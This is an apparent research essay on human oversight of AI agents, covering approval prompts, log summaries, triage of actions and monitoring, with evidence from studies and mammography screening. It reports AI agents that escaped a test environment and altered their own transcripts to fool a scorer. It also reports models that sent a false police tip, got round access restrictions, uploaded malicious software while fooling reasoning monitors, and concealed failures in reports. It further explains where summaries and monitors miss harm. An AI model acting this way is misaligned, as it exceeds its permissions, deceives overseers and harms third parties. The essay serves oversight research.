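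Some evidence suggests that people can stay attentive as approvals pile up. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped reading prompts so they could watch the work as a whole. People might also adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust.

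### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberately making approval harder at important moments. A user might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what assumption the approval depends on. They report early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason to remove these steps.

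The evidence for forcing people to wait is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues that tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets. Slowing people's responses and having them work in pairs both failed. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forced delay did reduce the shift in threshold. A question that makes the user examine the action seems more promising than a countdown, during which they can think about something else.

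For rotation, Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy. Halfway through, some participants spent ten minutes doing the automated gauge-watching task themselves. After handing it back, they noticed more of the automation's failures than people who had never taken over. This is good evidence that a short spell of manual work can restore attention, at least for a while.

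The same experiment gives some support to practice, which Bainbridge had recommended as a short period of manual control during each shift. But the experiment lasted only hours, so it can't show whether regular practice preserves a programmer's skill over years. Practice also takes time away from review, and ten minutes of unassisted work in every hour would reduce an overseer's capacity by a sixth.

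Another proposal is to plant known errors and see whether the overseer catches them. This is a good way to measure detection, since Evans and colleagues and Anthropic both used it to reveal misses that nobody would otherwise have noticed. It is less clear whether it improves detection. In the study of seven methods, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did no better than having two people read each mammogram.

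Making danger feel common would also require planting many errors. If one real prompt in a thousand is dangerous, raising the share to 10% takes about 110 fake dangerous prompts per thousand real ones. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often. Telling users that some prompts are tests might avoid this, but they could then dismiss a real danger as a test.

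### Why people examine plans but not single actions

Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. So the same people who approve nearly every command are willing to say no in other situations.

This is probably partly because a plan is easier to judge. A developer who asked for a faster login page can see that a plan to rewrite the whole user database is wrong. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, but most approval prompts in real products show only a one-line raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

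Even a clear command may not give a person enough information to judge it, because what they need to know may lie outside the action itself (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). For example, sending a file to a colleague can be harmless, but not if the agent copied confidential salaries into it ten steps earlier.

Plans also come less often than commands, usually before the work starts, and rejecting one gets the user a better plan. Users find something to change in more than a third of plans, which gives them a reason to keep checking. They rarely object to commands, so the rare-target effect makes them more likely to miss a bad one.

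Developers most often notice faults that a plan can reveal. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

Overseers should therefore spend more time on plans and less on routine commands. Reviewing a hundred prompts at eight seconds each, roughly the pace in Yan's experiment, takes about 13 minutes. In that time, an overseer could spend more than six minutes on each of two plans.

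But a high rejection rate doesn't prove that people catch dangerous plans. Many rejections may concern taste or convenience, and Anthropic's testers never saw a dangerous plan. An agent can also depart from a plan after its user has approved it, and a sensible plan can still include a command that deletes the wrong folder. So some individual actions still deserve a person's full attention, particularly those that are hard to undo. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

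## What summaries show an overseer, and what they leave out

A developer who has carefully examined an agent's plan still has to check whether the agent followed it. Reading the full record of a long task takes too much time, so many products provide a summary. A summary can save the overseer hours, but the overseer then depends on it to include what matters.

Not every agent needs a summary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. The difficulty arises with agents that work alone for hours.

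### From a long record to one page

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so software usually summarises a long record in stages, a method called hierarchical summarisation. The software splits the record into pieces, has a model summarise each one, and joins the summaries. If the result is still too long, it repeats these steps until a single page remains.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (OpenAI, 2021) used the method to summarise whole books with a version of GPT-3. OpenAI was interested in oversight, because checking a summary of a whole book takes a person many hours, but checking a summary of one section against the summaries of its parts takes minutes. People who had read the books rated the summaries out of seven, and only 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, about the average for a human-written one. Current models write far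 better, but the later stages still work from summaries rather than the original text.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic used summaries to monitor a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model first reduces each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens about what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the potential harm and cites typical interactions so that a person can check them.

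Combining summaries can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. A click on a website button may be part of an ordinary test or one of thousands in a scheme to defraud advertisers. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though its instructions didn't specifically mention such purchases.

When a summary is built in stages, a later stage can only combine what the earlier ones kept. If the summary of one piece leaves out a new administrator account, no later stage can connect that account with the removal of logging in another piece.

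Some newer systems summarise as the agent works. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes one in which a model compares the screen before and after each action and writes a short description of what changed. An automated checker then uses these descriptions instead of the screenshots to judge the next action. Like a person reading a summary, the checker has no access to what the descriptions leave out.

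Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, present software that uses fixed rules to sort pieces of the record into groups of related behaviour and to link the groups. Each piece keeps its original wording and location. A model then reads the pieces most relevant to the task and points out decisions the user should check. Keeping the original wording prevents rewording errors, although the software can still select the wrong pieces.

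### Why a summary can help without adding information

A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what any summary can contain. Let H be whether a harm occurred, R the record, and S a summary made only from the record. Then

I(H; S) ≤ I(H; R)

where I is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. In plain words, rewriting a record can lose information about the harm but can't add any. If an agent deleted a file and nothing in the record indicates that it was the only copy, no summariser can discover that from the record alone.

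The theorem is about what a text contains, but an overseer cares about what they can learn from it in ten minutes. Suppose a 2-million-token record contains one harmful step of 200 tokens. Reading the whole record at 240 words a minute would take about 104 hours. In ten minutes, a person can read 3,200 tokens, or 16 passages of 200 tokens each. The record has 10,000 such passages, so a random sample of 16 has a 0.16% chance of including the harmful step.

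Now suppose that software cuts the record to 1,000 tokens in three stages:

1. It splits the record into 200 pieces of 10,000 tokens and summarises each in 800, which leaves 160,000 tokens.
2. It splits those into 16 pieces of 10,000 tokens and again summarises each in 800, which leaves 12,800.
3. It summarises the 12,800 tokens in 1,000.

If every step got space in proportion to its length, the harmful one would get a tenth of a token on the final page. It reaches that page only if the model ranks it above most of the surrounding text at all three stages. If the chance of that is 0.9 each time, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. At 0.99 it is 0.97, and at 0.5 it is 0.125.

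Even a one-in-eight chance that the harm reaches the page is nearly 80 times better than the random sample's chance of including it, and the page takes only about three minutes to read. A summary therefore greatly raises the throughput limit for a single rare event. But even if each of the three stages has a 0.9 chance of keeping the harm, the page omits it 27% of the time, and the overseer then sees nothing wrong.

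Sampling does much better with common faults. If an agent invents a figure in one passage out of twenty, 16 random passages have a 56% chance of including at least one invented figure, while a summary might repeat the invented figures as facts. An overseer with ten minutes could spend three on the summary and then sample about 11 raw passages, which would have a 43% chance of including an invented figure.

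The 0.9 is also an average over very different harms. A model might nearly always mention a deleted database and almost never mention a small change to how a program counts customers. A summary can also mention an action without showing that it was harmful. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gives the example of a lost directory that held the only copy of a long-running experiment, representing weeks of computation. A summary might accurately report that the agent "cleared old files to free space", which gives the overseer no reason to ask whether there was a backup.

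### How much real summaries omit and distort

Sumers and colleagues report that Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether there was harm. The summaries came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now two years old, so newer models probably do better.

These are good results, but summaries with minor deficiencies counted as passes, and the results cover only the first stage. They are also for interactions in general, so they provide little evidence about the few in which a user or agent tried to hide something. For the reports on whole users, reviewers looked at the underlying prompts only if they agreed that the report suggested a violation. This procedure catches false alarms, but reviewers would not have checked the prompts behind a report that wrongly made a user look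 harmless.

Summaries can also make a finding sound broader than it was. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. A typical error was turning "the drug helped patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones, and asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse.

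Those models are also old, and science papers differ from agent logs. But the same fault would be easy to miss in a summary of a log. The summary could shorten "the tests for the login page passed" to "the tests passed", and an overseer would assume that the agent had also tested the payment system.

A summariser can also report harm that never happened. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator that sometimes reported actions that don't appear in the agent's record, and carried the false claims into later stages. The instructions for people checking the evaluator tell them to compare each claimed action with the screenshots, and warn that the summariser may point to the wrong step.

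Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured what summaries do for the people who read them. They gave 12 employees of a large technology firm some completed web research by an agent, with one of three kinds of summary, and asked whether the agent's answer was correct:

| Kind of summary | Wrong answers recognised | All answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 57% |
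| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 63% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% |

Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But the participants' explanations make the ranking plausible. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process. Visiting the right website is a reasonable step even if the agent then misreads the price.

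The checklist helped partly because it listed what the agent had assumed or failed to find. In an earlier study by the same team, participants asked an agent to compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family. When the agent couldn't find the youth price, it usually made one up. This happened to six people, and only three noticed. A summary of what the agent did can easily leave out that it never found the price.

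### The shortcuts that developers use

Even a good summary is useful only if people read it critically. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. The developers rarely watched agents at work. When they reviewed the results, many relied on four shortcuts:

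- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, or the agent's own summary of its changes, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Relying on the plan is the riskiest of these for long tasks. An agent writes its plan before starting, so the plan doesn't show where the agent later departed from it. Some of the developers knew this happens. One said an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. Others still judged the work by the plan, including one who looked only at the plan and the result and didn't care what the agent did in between.

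Passing tests are better evidence, but only about what the tests cover. Sun and colleagues planted 500 changes that altered a program's documented behaviour without causing any existing tests to fail. In one example, a scoring program that should accept only exact matches instead accepts any answer with a similar meaning. All the tests still pass, but the scores now include inexact matches without the user knowing.

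A developer who skimmed the agent's closing summary concluded that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". He had compared its actions with its stated reasons, so he had checked that it was consistent but not that it was right. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the results more if they agreed. Comparing results helps catch random mistakes, but not a mistake that both agents make.

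One developer avoided shortcuts with code that would become part of a larger system, reading every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how it worked. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, for which a quick look may be enough. The interviews don't show how many faults the developers missed by taking shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, not laziness. The same shortcuts would be more dangerous with agents that run for a day.

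### When the agent writes its own report

An agent's closing report is the summary that takes the least effort to read, and often the only one a user reads. But an agent that misunderstood its task will probably still report success. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tests, the agent logged that it had added three items to a pizza order. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

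*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research on agents that concealed failures in their reports, and on models whose stated reasoning did not match what drove their actions. One developer interviewed for the paper estimated that an agent is wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and sounds so confident that the user can't tell.

An agent may even tamper with the record that someone else would summarise. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident using about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports METR's finding that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scoring program would read them. METR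 found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

The data-processing inequality applies here, since no summariser can restore what an agent has removed from the summariser's only source. But an imperfect record can still be worth reading. OpenAI claims, in a report on the incident that Henry quotes, that its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if the system had been running.

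Overseers can protect themselves by using evidence the agent doesn't write. A server can keep its own log where the agent can't edit it, and a program can compare the files, accounts and payments before and after a task. In the pizza example, checking the cart would have been quicker and more reliable than reading any description of how the agent filled it.

### Turning a model's internal activity into text

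Written records may also become less informative because models can do more without writing anything down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also notes OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

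One response is to read the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent information inside it as it runs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Nobody knows in advance what a given activation means, so Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

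Ordinary summaries have no such built-in test for lost information. The test is imperfect, though, because a reconstruction can be close overall and still lack a small, important part, just as a good summary of 2 million tokens can omit 200 important ones. The training also doesn't explicitly reward explanations for being faithful or easy to interpret, so the second copy might recover the right numbers from a sentence that a human would misunderstand.

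The method has revealed things that a transcript could not. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the explanations showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the activations are a source of information separate from the transcript.

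Such tools may still leave out a great deal. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that a model can report only part of its internal activity, and that a much larger part is automatic processing it can't report. Their technique finds the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, so it could miss a harmful tendency that operates only in the automatic part.

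The explanations also give the overseer more to read. If a tool wrote 100 tokens about one in every hundred tokens of the 2-million-token record, it would produce another 2 million tokens. The overseer would need software to read most of the explanations first. Lindsey nevertheless thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly, because written reasoning may reveal less as models improve.

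### Links, planted faults, second summaries and questions

The most common remedy is to link each claim in a summary to the part of the record that supports it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this with 12 new participants. Their interface linked a checklist of requirements and assumptions to the agent's record, with highlighted screenshots. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary display and 37 with the links. When they recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the links, compared with 271 with the ordinary display.

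The links saved some time, but they made people more confident in their mistakes. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the links and 3.6 without. The researchers had filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a false claim in that account got a green tick. The study was small, and participants could use the web to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the links' benefit.

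Links seem to help automated readers more. With Sun and colleagues' method, all eight models tested were better at finding the planted changes, scoring higher in 23 of 24 comparisons and tying in the other. But no model scored above 0.73 on any of the three measures, so many changes were still missed or poorly located. Links also can't reveal an omission, because a step the summary leaves out has no claim to link from. To find omissions, someone has to look at parts of the record that the summary doesn't cite, even when the summary looks clean.

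An operator can measure omissions directly by planting known harmful steps in old records, running the summariser, and counting how many reach the final page. A program can search for the planted steps after each stage, so the test shows where they disappear and takes little human time. If 73 of 100 planted steps survive, the true survival rate is probably between about 64% and 81%. To be 95% confident that the summariser omits fewer than 1%, the operator would need to plant about 300 steps and find no omissions. The result applies only to harms like the planted ones, and real harms may be subtler than anything the operator thought of.

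A second summary, written independently, could include a harmful step that the first left out. If each has a 73% chance of including the step and their misses are unrelated, at least one includes it 93% of the time. But models built alike may miss the same steps. If both models always miss the same 20% of harmful steps, and their other misses are unrelated, the second summary raises the share caught only from 73% to about 79%. Reading two summaries also takes twice as long, unless software shows the overseer only the differences. The overseer has good reason to check the record when the summaries differ, but their agreement is only weak evidence that nothing is missing.

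Overseers who can ask questions about the record avoid some of the losses from repeated summarising. If an overseer asks whether the agent deleted anything it hadn't created, a model can check each piece of the original record for such deletions. Whether a harmful step reaches the overseer then depends on one judgement instead of three, so if each judgement has a 90% chance of keeping the step, its chance of reaching the overseer rises from 73% to 90%. The model can answer wrongly, so each answer needs a link to the record.

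This works only if people ask the right questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. Writing the questions before the task starts would help, since the overseer then has time to think about what could go wrong. Some questions, such as which files disappeared during the task, don't need a model's judgement. Comparing the disk before and after finds every missing file, including any deleted by a script, which a search of the record for "delete" would miss.

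## Choosing which cases a person looks at

Summaries and well-chosen questions make it quicker to check one agent's record. But a company with thousands of agents produces more records than its staff could open, even in summary, so it also has to decide which ones a person will look at. Triage usually works like this:

1. A program scores every item for how likely it is to be harmful. An item can be a single action, a code change or a whole record.
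2. It ranks the items by score.
3. It sends the top few to a person, up to the review budget.
4. The rest go through without anyone looking at them.

Some programmers already work this way. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) describes using coding agents to sort the changes that people propose to his open-source projects.

### What 200 reviews can find

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its staff can review 200. If they choose at random, they review 0.2% of the actions and find one harmful action about every 50 days.

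Now suppose a scoring program puts 8 of the 10 harmful actions in its top 200. Staff then have 8 in front of them every day, 400 times as many as before, without reading any faster. The program's performance has three parts:

- The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it doesn't flag, here 2 of 10, or 20%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of safe actions that it flags, here 192 of 99,990, or 0.19%.
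- The share of flags that are real is 8 of 200, or 4%.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.19%, 24 of every 25 flags are false, because safe actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. Still, a reviewer who finds a harmful action in one of every 25 items has more reason to stay alert than one who finds it in one of every 10,000. Reviewers will nonetheless miss some of the 8 harmful actions that were flagged, as people do with any rare target.

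### What a random audit can find

Nobody sees the other two harmful actions each day. To learn about them, the company could have someone audit 100 random unflagged actions a day, on top of the 200 reviews. With 99,800 unflagged actions a day, the auditor would take about 500 days on average to find a harmful one. After 500 days, there would still be a 37% chance that the auditor had found none.

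Finding no harm in a random sample of unflagged actions still puts an upper limit on the share that is harmful. If that share is p, the chance that n random actions are all safe is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", a reviewer who finds no harm in n random actions can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/n.

| Length of clean audit | Actions checked | Upper limit on the rate | Harmful actions a day that could still be passing |
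|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| One year | 36,500 | 0.008% | 8 |
| Four years | 146,000 | 0.002% | 2 |

After a clean month, the company can't rule out 100 unseen harmful actions a day. It knows about the 8 that its staff found, but not that the true total is 10. It would need four clean years to be confident that no more than about two others were going unseen each day. That calculation assumes a constant rate, but the agents would have changed many times in four years.

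Audits are much better at catching common problems than rare ones. If a new version of the agent starts doing something harmful in 1% of its actions and the scoring program misses it, 100 random checks a day have a 63% chance of finding an example on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. An audit is therefore worth having even if it almost never finds anything.

The auditor could instead check actions ranked just below the cut-off. If one of the two missed actions usually ranks between 201 and 1,200, checking 100 of those 1,000 actions a day would find a missed action about every ten days. But it would not find the other missed action, which the program ranks among the safest 98,800.

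### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence that triage works comes from medicine. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial took place within Sweden's national breast-screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's scan, as is normal practice. In the other, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The software also helped the radiologists detect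 cancers in the scans they read.

The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The detection figures in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the rest from Gommers and colleagues:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
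|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Miss rate | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

With AI triage, radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and screening found more cancers without more false alarms.

The result for interval cancers is less certain than AusDoc's headline implies. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse. AI-supported screening passed that test, but the trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

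The miss rate could also have fallen partly because the software found additional tumours that would never have caused symptoms, and finding those does not benefit the women. But most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of benefit.

MASAI tested a mild form of triage, because a person still read every scan. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. If the other 10% went to two, total reading fell by 45% compared with two readers for every scan, which is almost exactly the saving in the trial. The saving can never exceed half while every scan still needs one reader. An overseer who can review only 200 of 100,000 actions has to leave 99.8% unread, and the trial doesn't show that this would be safe. It also can't separate the effect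 of sorting the scans from the effect of the software's help in reading them.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that whoever runs the programme, rather than the software, determines the size of the saving by choosing the threshold. A company can likewise cut its review work by any amount it likes, so a large saving isn't evidence that the triage is good.

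### Why the trial could measure what it missed

Researchers could measure misses in MASAI because a missed cancer is usually discovered later. A woman finds a lump, a doctor diagnoses it, and researchers can go back to her earlier scan. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, did this for 429 women in southern Sweden. They ran the software on each woman's last scan before her diagnosis, while two radiologists judged whether the cancer had been visible. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software MASAI used correctly classifies about half of interval cancers, so researchers know something about what it misses.

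Tumours also looked much the same at the end of the trial as at the start, so results from 2022 are still informative in 2026. AI agents change faster. Anthropic released two versions of its top Claude model between September and November 2026, and a two-year follow-up of either would describe an agent that few people still used.

Unlike a tumour, an agent can adapt to the software that checks it. What a scoring program reads often includes the agent's own words, so an agent that is trying to hide something, or has merely convinced itself that it is doing no harm, can lower its own score.

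Finally, cancer was fairly common. Cancers found at screening and interval cancers together came to about 8 per 1,000 women, 80 times the rate of harmful actions in the company example. Even at that rate, a trial of more than 100,000 women couldn't settle whether interval cancers fell.

### When there are too many flags

In an interim analysis of MASAI, 28% of the women whom radiologists recalled for more tests had cancer. Few alert systems are right nearly that often, and many send an alert whenever a score passes a threshold, however little time people have to review it.

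Suppose the company in the example lowers its threshold to catch a ninth harmful action, and the number of flags rises from 200 to 2,000 a day. The scoring program's miss rate falls from 20% to 10%, but staff still have time to review only 200 flags. If the flags arrive in no particular order, staff will find 0.9 harmful actions a day on average, instead of 8.

Hospitals have had too many false and needless alarms for years. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded the patient monitors in five American intensive care units for 31 days. Each bed produced 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes, and 89% of the heart-rhythm alarms the researchers checked were false. In a children's hospital, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) found that nurses responded more slowly when there had been more needless alarms in the previous two hours.

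Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many of the overrides were probably right, since a doctor may know that a patient has taken both drugs safely for years. Like the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, these override rates don't measure how often people dismissed a real danger.

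In security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's networks for attacks, many alerts go unread. The security company Vectra AI surveyed 2,000 analysts in 2023. Their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, and the analysts said they couldn't deal with 67% of them. These figures are the analysts' own estimates, and Vectra sells software that it says reduces alerts.

People who fall behind also do triage, but without a rule. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers, collected by Faros AI, another company that sells to this market. The number of code changes merged without review rose by 31.3% as teams used AI more. Osmani notes that nobody decided to stop reviewing. Which changes went unread presumably depended on who was busy that day, so a dangerous change was as likely to be merged unread as a harmless one. A ranked list with a fixed length would at least have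 put the riskiest changes first.

### Monitoring at Anthropic

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide during an automated test. The test involved inventing and performing tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police had treated the tip as spam and never investigated it, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

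The tip was three sentences long, so a person could have judged it in seconds. The test's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but didn't mention submitting forms. A program that only compared the model's actions with its instructions might have given the tip a low score. Triage depends on somebody anticipating the kind of harm, or on a scoring program that can recognise harm nobody described to it.

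Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the tip along with three other kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got round restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web access. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It has since built tools that blocked all these cases in tests, but the people who built them already knew what to look for, so the tests are weak evidence of how the tools would handle a new kind of behaviour.

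Another investigation went wrong at an earlier step, in choosing which records to search. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In a September assessment, Anthropic reported that this search had left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, so the agent could not have flagged it. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, which was to investigate the incidents.

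Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. At ten minutes each, one person would have needed about 770 working years to review the 9.2 million alone, so people could not have done this search without machine triage.

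It is harder to say how much the clean result proves. The search found all four known incidents, but that is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a catch rate as low as 47%, and the people who designed the search knew what those four looked like. The first scan also set aside about 472 million transcripts. If people had checked 3,000 of these at random and found nothing, then by the rule of three, up to 472,000 could still have something wrong in them. Incidents as serious as a break-in are surely much rarer than that, and victims might report some of them, but a random audit of any practical size couldn't show that they are that rare.

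METR's researchers also doubted Anthropic's monitoring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

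METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. METR did not test the monitoring itself, and outsiders can't judge the examples because they haven't seen them. But Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, and it removed nothing. This makes METR's unfavourable judgement more credible than a favourable one would have been.

Even accurate triage can come too late if it runs after the event. The police received the false tip as soon as Claude submitted it, so a review the next morning could not have stopped it and could only have led to an earlier apology. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a different order for handling attempts to escape a test environment. A program first blocks the action and ends the task, then alerts a person. The person's reaction time then matters much less, provided that the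 program detects the attempt.

### Handing over the doubtful cases

Instead of always sending people the top 200, a system can decide case by case whether to ask. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a program that sorts items into classes should decline to decide. Applied to an agent's actions, the same reasoning says to refer an action to a person when

p × L > c

where p is the estimated chance that the action is harmful, L is the damage it would do, and c is the cost of a review. If a review costs $20 and the harm would cost $10,000, the system should ask whenever p is above 0.2%.

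The rule also improves an ordinary ranking. A 1% chance of destroying a $1 million database is an expected loss of $10,000, while a 50% chance of a mistaken $50 refund is an expected loss of $25. The company should rank its actions by expected loss, p × L, rather than by p alone, and use its 200 reviews on the actions that rank highest.

A newer approach, learning to defer, also considers the person's abilities. The system learns from past cases where people tend to do better than the model, and hands similar cases to them. In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested such a method on past British mammograms. Compared with the normal practice of two readers, it cut false alarms by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% without missing more cancers. The workload reduction was larger than MASAI's, but the test used old scans, so its results did not affect anyone's treatment.

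All these methods need the model's estimates to be roughly right. A rule that sends uncertain cases to a person will miss cases where the model is wrong with high confidence. If a model gives a harmful action a 0.001% chance of being harmful, the expected loss in the $10,000 example is ten cents, and the system won't send the action to a person.

In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programs get their components, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic later tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have caught the three incidents it had disclosed in July. They caught the other two but missed this one, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitors accepted this mistaken claim. Anthropic concluded that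 Claude's reasoning was biased, since there was plenty of evidence that the internet it was using was real.

A company can check its model's estimates of harm only where they are fairly high. If the model gives a group of actions a 1% chance of harm, reviewing a few hundred of them will show whether that is far too low. The model's confident errors are among the actions it ranks as least likely to be harmful. Confirming that no more than 0.002% of those actions are harmful would take about 150,000 reviews that found no harm, which is too many to be practical.

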